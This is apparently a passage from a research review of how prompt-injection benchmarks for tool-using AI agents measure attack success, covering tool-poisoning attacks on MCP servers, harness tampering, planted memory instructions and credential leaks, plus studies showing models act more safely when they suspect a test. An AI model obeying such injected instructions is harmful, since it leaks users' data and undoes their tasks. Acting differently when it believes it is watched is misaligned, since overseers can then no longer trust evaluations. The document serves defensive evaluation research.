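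The scoring programs marked 11.4% of Sonnet 4.6's runs as successful attacks, more than three times the judge's figure. Some of these may be false alarms, and others may be attacks that the judge missed.

At least some of the resistance was real. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 14 runs in which an agent explicitly recognised an injection, 13 of them by Sonnet 4.6. In one, the agent was writing documentation when it read a planted request to enable remote access. It called the request social engineering and kept writing. But the judge scored the user's task as incomplete in all 14 runs. A rerun with the same step limit for every model and no fee limit would show how much of the 3.2% is due to the cap.

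An agent can also stop early because the attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues describe agents that believed a planted business rule or a false error message and gave up on the task. If the attacker wanted to stop the work, the attack succeeded, but a judge may record it as a refusal. In an earlier version of their data, the judge labelled 100 runs as refusals, and the user's task was incomplete in 98 of them.

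In 972 of INFUSE's 41,824 attack runs, the logs contain no call to a model. If no model ran, the attack could not have succeeded, so counting these runs lowers the ASR. They make up only 2.3% of the total, so excluding them would barely change the average, but it could change a single model's ASR more if most of them belonged to that model.

### Tasks that don't depend on what the agent reads

A test without any of these faults can still set tasks that are too simple. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues reviewed five benchmarks, including AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and found that the user's request alone usually determines what the agent should do next. In real use, the next step often depends on what the agent reads. A user might ask an agent to follow the installation steps in a file, or to move an event indoors if the forecast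 is bad.

This weakness makes crude defences look too good, though it doesn't necessarily change the ASR of an undefended model. A defence that stops the agent from acting on anything in a tool output will bring the ASR close to zero. It will reduce utility only slightly on tasks like these, but it might make the agent useless for real work. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 published defences they reviewed can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. A model trained to ignore every instruction in a tool output would also look better on these tests than it should.

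The criticism is somewhat overstated. Wang and colleagues include tasks in which the agent has to copy a value from an earlier tool output, and AgentDojo's bill-paying task also requires this. The criticism applies better to tasks in which the agent must choose its next action from what it reads, or follow a document because the user told it to. Such tasks are also harder to score, because obeying the document is correct until it asks for something the user would not have wanted.

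Wang and colleagues also argue that strict matching of text or final states makes the ASR too low. Shaw found that a loose rule made it too high. A researcher therefore has to check samples of both the successes and the failures, since tightening a rule to remove false successes may make it miss real ones.

### Checks before trusting a rate

Some faults can be caught before paying for a single run. Shaw's harness rejects a set of test cases if:

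- the place where the payload should go doesn't exist
- the payload is in a file or message that the user's task never requires
- the success condition names a tool or a database column that isn't there
- the environment doesn't support the tools that the user's task needs

These checks show that the agent can reach the payload, but it may still not do so in a given run. Rashidi's agents often finished before opening the source that held the payload. When the measured rate is low, the researcher should therefore first count the runs in which the payload appears in the model's input. Placing a random marker beside the payload makes these runs easy to find with a text search. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar markers, called canaries, but uses them to catch agents that cheat on a test, by hiding them where an honest agent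 has no reason to look.

The next step is to count the runs that ended at a time, step or cost limit, and to give the agent the attacker's tasks as ordinary requests to see whether it can do them. Running the same attacks on a model known to be susceptible also helps. If that model's rate is also close to zero, the attacks are weak or the test is broken.

The most useful check on a high rate is to run every scenario without a payload and apply the same scoring rule. Any "success" in those runs is a false alarm. Rashidi did this and found none. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, this check would have exposed the rule based on tool names almost immediately. The researcher should also confirm that the model itself wrote each call that counted, which would have revealed the tools that Agent Security Bench added to the plan.

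One run per case is weak evidence in either direction, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who write mainly about agents that do security work, recommend repeating each task and reporting the variance and the worst case as well as the average. They also recommend monitoring tool calls and file access from outside the agent's environment. Researchers who save these records can correct a scoring rule without rerunning the agents, as Shaw did for the 258 attack runs.

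## From test servers to real tool ecosystems

Even a test with none of these faults may put the agent in a situation its users never would. Several newer benchmarks are designed to be more realistic, with real servers, real tools or finished products, but their attack success rates differ widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed 34.3% of the attacks in MCPTox. Attacks on the same model succeeded 33.1% of the time in one 2026 benchmark and 89.3% in another, though both were meant to be more realistic.

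### What "real-world" means in each benchmark

The benchmarks fall into a rough order, from the least realistic to the most:

1. The researchers invent the tools. The servers in *MCP Pitfall Lab* run inside the test program, and AgentDojo's inboxes and bank accounts exist only in its simulation. The text around a payload can still be lifelike. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that AgentDojo puts payloads inside realistic emails and files instead of adding them to the end of a tool's response.
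2. The tool descriptions are real, but nothing runs. MCPTox gives the model tool lists from 45 working servers and records the call it proposes. The agent never finds out whether the call would have worked.
3. Real tools run in a sandbox, on data that the researchers put there. MSB works this way, as does the framework that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, built around prepared inboxes, web pages and virtual financial accounts. Changes the agent makes there persist from one step to the next.
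4. The agent works through a task of several turns on real MCP servers, as in the benchmark that Zong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, presented at a machine-learning conference, ICLR.
5. The researchers attack a finished product, such as Cursor, while it works on a real project.

A single ranking hides some differences, because a benchmark can have real tools and an artificial harness, or the reverse. Zong and colleagues compare six benchmarks and mark MCPSecBench as lacking real-world integration. The mark refers to the servers, but Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark on real harnesses, namely Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and Cursor. *AgentCanary* contains a similar comparison, and in both papers the only benchmark with a tick in every column is the paper's own.

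Tests can also model the attacker unrealistically. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier tests of web agents for either using implausible scenarios or giving the attacker too much power. In the 2026 public competition, participants could read the whole conversation before writing a payload.

### MCP-SafetyBench

Zong and colleagues took tasks from MCP-Universe, an existing test of agents on real servers, and attached one attack to each. The 245 cases cover browser automation, financial analysis, navigation, code repositories and web search. In one case, the user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but a poisoned tool description changes the company to Tesla. The agent then makes a sensible plan but looks up the wrong stock. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker got the intended result.

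| Model | ASR | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 15.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.8% | 19.6% |
| Grok 4 | 40.4% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 | 37.6% | 15.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 37.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.1% | 15.1% |
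| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.4% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.8% | 10.2% |

With 245 cases, each attack success rate (ASR) has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. The researchers ran every case three times. Each published rate corresponds to a whole number of the 245 cases, so they apparently merged the three runs into one verdict per case. Counting a case as hijacked if any run was hijacked would give a higher rate than counting it only if most runs were.

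Models that completed more tasks also tended to obey more attacks. Zong and colleagues call this a trade-off between safety and utility, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.57 (p = 0.041). The result is fragile, because the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.85, and without o4-mini the correlation falls to 0.47 and is no longer statistically significant. As in MSB, both measures come from the same runs and depend on the agent's ability to call tools. The completion rates are also very low, partly because nearly half of the attacks are designed to make the task fail. A limit of 2,048 output tokens may also have cut some reasoning models short. Completion rates from runs without an attack would measure utility better.

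The average ASR also combines very different attacks. About 12% of the cases tamper with the harness, for example by rewriting the user's request before the model reads it. These attacks succeeded 81.9% of the time, which is unsurprising because the model can't access the original request. They account for about a quarter of all successes, and without them the average would fall from 39.9% to about 34%.

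Tool-poisoning attacks that redirected the agent to another tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, while the other five kinds averaged 19.1%. In MCPTox, however, attacks that changed a parameter succeeded more often than those that redirected the agent. The ranking of attack types therefore doesn't seem to carry over between the two benchmarks, although parameter attacks here may have done better than the 19.1% average.

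### MCP-TDP and its 32 cases

*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested only poisoned tool descriptions. Its benchmark, MCP-TDP, runs real actions in Docker containers, isolated environments that the researchers can reset after each run. All eight models used the same harness, the agent client Cline. Scripts gathered traces such as altered files and server logs, and a person confirmed each successful attack.

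The average attack success rate was 88%, ranging from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o obeyed 98% of the malicious instructions to run commands and 100% of those in the other five categories. It also completed almost all of the users' tasks, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

MCP-TDP has only 32 cases, and running each one five times doesn't add new attacks. If GPT-4o obeyed all 32, the Wilson interval would run from 89% to 100%, which would be good evidence that it usually obeys attacks like these. But the six categories average only about five cases each. Five successes in five cases would give an interval of 57% to 100%, which is too wide to tell which kind of attack GPT-4o resists best.

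Some of the published rates also don't fit the stated number of runs. A rate of 98% requires at least 40 runs, which is eight cases run five times each. At least one model has a rate of 98% in each of five categories, which would require at least 40 cases, but the benchmark has only 32. Differences of a few points aren't reliable until the researchers explain this.

The same caution applies to what Liu and colleagues call the "Firewall Fallacy". Adding a safety filter lowered GPT-4o's ASR from 99.7% to 84.4% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.0% to 99.8%. Gemini's increase of 1.8 points is smaller than one case in 32, which is about 3.1 points. The results support the claim that the filter was weak, but they don't show that it made Gemini more vulnerable.

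GPT-4o's ASR was 42.0% in MCP-SafetyBench and almost 100% in MCP-TDP, although both run real tools. One likely reason is that MCP-TDP presents the harmful action as a requirement of a tool that the user's task needs, while MCP-SafetyBench covers a much wider range of attacks, including several that rarely work. Using real tools therefore doesn't make a benchmark's average ASR a better estimate of how often agents obey attacks in general.

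Some agents in MCP-TDP, mainly DeepSeek and Claude models, noticed the damage afterwards and tried to undo it. That could restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a password the agent has already sent.

### What test servers leave out

Real tool menus can be much longer than those in tests. The honest server in Shaikh and Montaruli's study offered five tools. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) sampled 20 popular MCP servers, and several offered more than 100 tools. The data company Scale AI built MCP-Atlas, a test of ordinary tool use in which agents see 10 to 25 tools, including five to ten plausible ones that the task doesn't need. Mistakes in choosing and calling tools caused about half to two-thirds of the failed tasks.

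A long list of tools might lower the ASR, because the agent could overlook the poisoned description or botch the call the attacker wants. It might also raise the ASR by giving the attacker more powerful tools to use. MCP-Atlas contains no attacks, so it can't show which effect is larger.

An account in daily use holds data, passwords and settings that a test account lacks. *GitInject* (2026) ran the same attacks in three simulators, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and in real pipelines that automatically test and release software. In the real pipelines, 14 of the compared attacks succeeded and 55 failed. Six of the attack tasks relied on credentials or settings found on a live machine, so a simulator without them would understate the danger. Two others worked in simulation but failed in the real pipelines, where the sandbox removed the secret or blocked outgoing traffic.

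Existing records may also help an agent decide when to stop. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents ordinary company requests and varied whether the company's records permitted them. Six models carried out a restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed it wasn't allowed, and in 10.3% when the relevant records were missing. Most of that gap came from four privacy tasks, and the study tested permissions, not injection. Still, it suggests that testing an agent in an empty account might make it look more obedient than it would be in a real one.

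Leaving the user out of a test can bias the measured rate in either direction. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) runs Claude Code without permission checks and Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox. The resulting rate may be too high for a careful user, but it would be closer to the truth for someone who skims the requests and clicks "Approve All". *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* warns that approving requests this way is enough for a poisoned tool to succeed.

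The measured ASR can also be too low because nobody is there to answer the agent's questions. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default prompt, but the transcripts showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers then told the model that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. In real use, the user might have supplied the missing details and let the attack continue.

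Tests of a model without its vendor's filters can greatly overstate the risk for people who use the vendor's own product. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

A server's reputation mostly affects which tools people install, and the model may never see it. In a related test, Liu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time when hidden in a tool the agent supposedly already trusted, compared with 82.8% when hidden in a new tool. Judging by the rates for individual models, there were probably 16 cases of each kind, so the difference is only about two cases per model. The payloads in the two groups also differed, so the effect of familiarity is hard to isolate. If the effect is real, tests that use only unfamiliar tools will understate the danger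 from a compromised popular one.

Short tests probably understate the danger as well. Li and colleagues report in *AgentCanary* that the most damaging attacks worked through persistent state or long chains of steps. An instruction that an attacker plants in the agent's memory may take effect in a later session, after a single-task test has ended.

The evidence on length within a task is less clear. Zong and colleagues suggest that longer sequences of tool calls explain why attacks succeeded more often in financial analysis (46.6%) than in web search (30.3%). The INFUSE results within individual models don't support this. A long session would still give an agent more chances to reach late payloads, which the agents in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* often didn't read.

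### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Li, Chew and colleagues studied this in *WARP*, using six frontier models and 4,608 runs from four injection benchmarks: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, WASP and DoomArena, a test for web agents. When asked what a run was for, the models identified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On three of the benchmarks, some models also identified runs as evaluations without being asked.

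Asking models whether they are being tested may itself make them suspect a test. The figure would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often the same models mistake ordinary work for a test.

Their experiment with DoomArena gives better evidence that suspecting a test affects the results. Adding an explicit sign that the run was an evaluation lowered the ASR by 10.9 percentage points, while adding other text of the same length did not lower it. DoomArena's usual rate for these models was 22.3%, so the sign may have prevented about half of the successful attacks. The models often suspected a test even without the sign, so this result doesn't show that real rates are twice as high as measured ones.

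The researchers also built 50 tasks that were more realistic and used adaptive attacks, which succeeded 80.7% of the time. The models were less likely to recognise these tasks as tests than they were with a version that lacked the realistic rewriting. But the attacks had changed too, so the models' failure to recognise the test may not explain all of the 58-point difference from DoomArena.

Results from other kinds of safety test also suggest that models act more safely when they suspect they are being tested, with exceptions. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation, compared with 39% of the others. This correlation may not be causal, since some scenarios may be both safer and easier to recognise as tests. In one episode, the model suspected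 a test, decided that it was probably supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it. *V³AST-Bench* also warns that a model may take more risks if it thinks the test measures how much work it completes.

### Incidents and deployed products

Researchers can make the attacks more realistic by starting from known incidents. *MCPThreatHive* describes one from 2025, in which crafted text in a code repository led agents using GitHub's MCP server to leak private data. Such an incident gives researchers a plausible place to put the payload and a plausible target.

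PromptArmor built FrontierBreach on this principle, adapting attack chains found by its threat-intelligence team to tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Attack success rates across 22 models ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Opus 5, with margins of error of about four points each, so the test doesn't show which of the two is more resistant. Opus 5 had the lower rate in the Gray Swan tests that the two models' developers published.

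FrontierBreach's attacks are generalised versions of the originals, and criminals may never have used an attack that a security team discovered. The results are useful as a second set of cases for current models, but they don't measure how often agents obey real-world attacks.

DeputyBench also draws on 37 public incidents, which inspired 18 of its 79 basic items, but those items concern permissions and don't measure injection.

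Testing a deployed product removes doubt about whether the test harness is realistic. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests of Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five real codebases, with 314 payloads hidden in outside material. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The original study, *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), reports rates of 66.9% to 84.1% for Cursor's automatic setting across projects. These rates are high for products that people were using, but both products have since changed.

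By contrast, all 6,000 attempts failed in the public challenge that Willison discussed, where people emailed a live OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to get it to reveal a secret. The assistant's prompt expressly told it not to reveal credentials or run code because of an email, and few ordinary users would write such specific rules. The model, the product and the location of the payload also differed from those in the coding tests, so it's unclear which difference made the assistant safer.

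### From susceptibility to risk

A perfect measurement of susceptibility would still leave two things unknown: how often an agent meets a poisoned tool, and how much damage follows when it obeys one. For a single session:

expected harm = chance of meeting an attack × chance that the agent obeys it × average damage

The ASR estimates only the middle term, and only for attacks like those in the test. A company with a more resistant agent can still face the greater risk if its agent encounters poisoned tools more often. Suppose one company's agent obeys 30% of poisoned tools, but the company vets its servers, so the agent encounters a poisoned tool in only 1 of every 10,000 sessions. Another company's agent obeys 3%, but staff install servers freely, so it encounters one in 1 of every 100 sessions. Over 100,000 sessions, the first company would have about three successful attacks and the second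 about 30.

Good figures for the first term are scarce. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 and found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged. That is a share of servers the vendor already considered suspicious, not of all MCP servers. The share of all servers would be 0.22% if it flagged 1% of them and 2.2% if it flagged 10%, assuming it missed no poisoned servers and wrongly identified none. Ox Security has a commercial interest in the problem, so an independent count would be valuable.

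A random sample avoids the first difficulty. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an earlier scan of 83 randomly chosen servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5%. That isn't a whole number of servers, but it must be about four or five, which gives a Wilson interval of roughly 2% to 13%. False alarms could account for much of the 5.5%. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions, so a scanner like that would report some poisoning even if every server were harmless.

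Other surveys count different things. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 27.2% of 1,360 MCP servers had at least one tool that an attacker could exploit, such as one that reads private files, but most of those servers may be benign. *Exposed by Design* (2026) uses "tool poisoning" both for descriptions that match known attack phrases and for weaknesses that its auditors find by sending a server a planted tool definition. The auditors also check for rug pulls by requesting the tool list again, in some cases 30 seconds later, so they would miss a server that waits a day before changing its tools.

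*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from five registries in mid-2025. Even a correct count of the poisoned servers wouldn't show how likely an agent is to encounter one, because people use some servers far more than others. Hundreds of poisoned servers that nobody installs would do less harm than one compromised server that thousands of companies use. The relevant figure is the share of sessions that include a poisoned tool, and measuring it would require usage records from the companies that run the agents.

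The damage from successful attacks varies just as widely. In MCP-SafetyBench, an agent that looks up the wrong stock adds as much to the attack success rate (ASR) as one that gives away a password. A company could estimate the damage separately for each kind of attack, based on what its agent can access. For example, removing access to payments would lower the risk even if the agent remained as easy to hijack.

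### Why researchers still use synthetic tests

Invented servers let a researcher change one thing and keep everything else the same. Zhao and Lin kept the user's request fixed and changed only the record that determined whether it was allowed, which would be hard to do in a working company. A simulated account also lets a program check exactly what the agent changed.

Synthetic tests are also easier to repeat. Scale AI fills the databases and files in MCP-Atlas with fixed data so that the right answers don't change over time. Live servers can disappear. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* started from a list of the 100 most popular MCP servers and had to remove three deleted projects and one archived project.

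Live attacks can also affect people who never agreed to take part. *AgentBoundary* (2026) runs its harmful tasks on mock data and local addresses rather than real accounts and public communication channels. In the OpenClaw challenge, Google suspended the assistant's account because it received so many emails.

Researchers can also use synthetic servers to measure the effect of the missing features. They could run the same attacks with five tools and then with 100, or add a simulated user who rejects a known share of calls. Leaving out a feature would be a minor fault if the ASR barely changed, but the next benchmark would need to include it if the ASR changed a lot.
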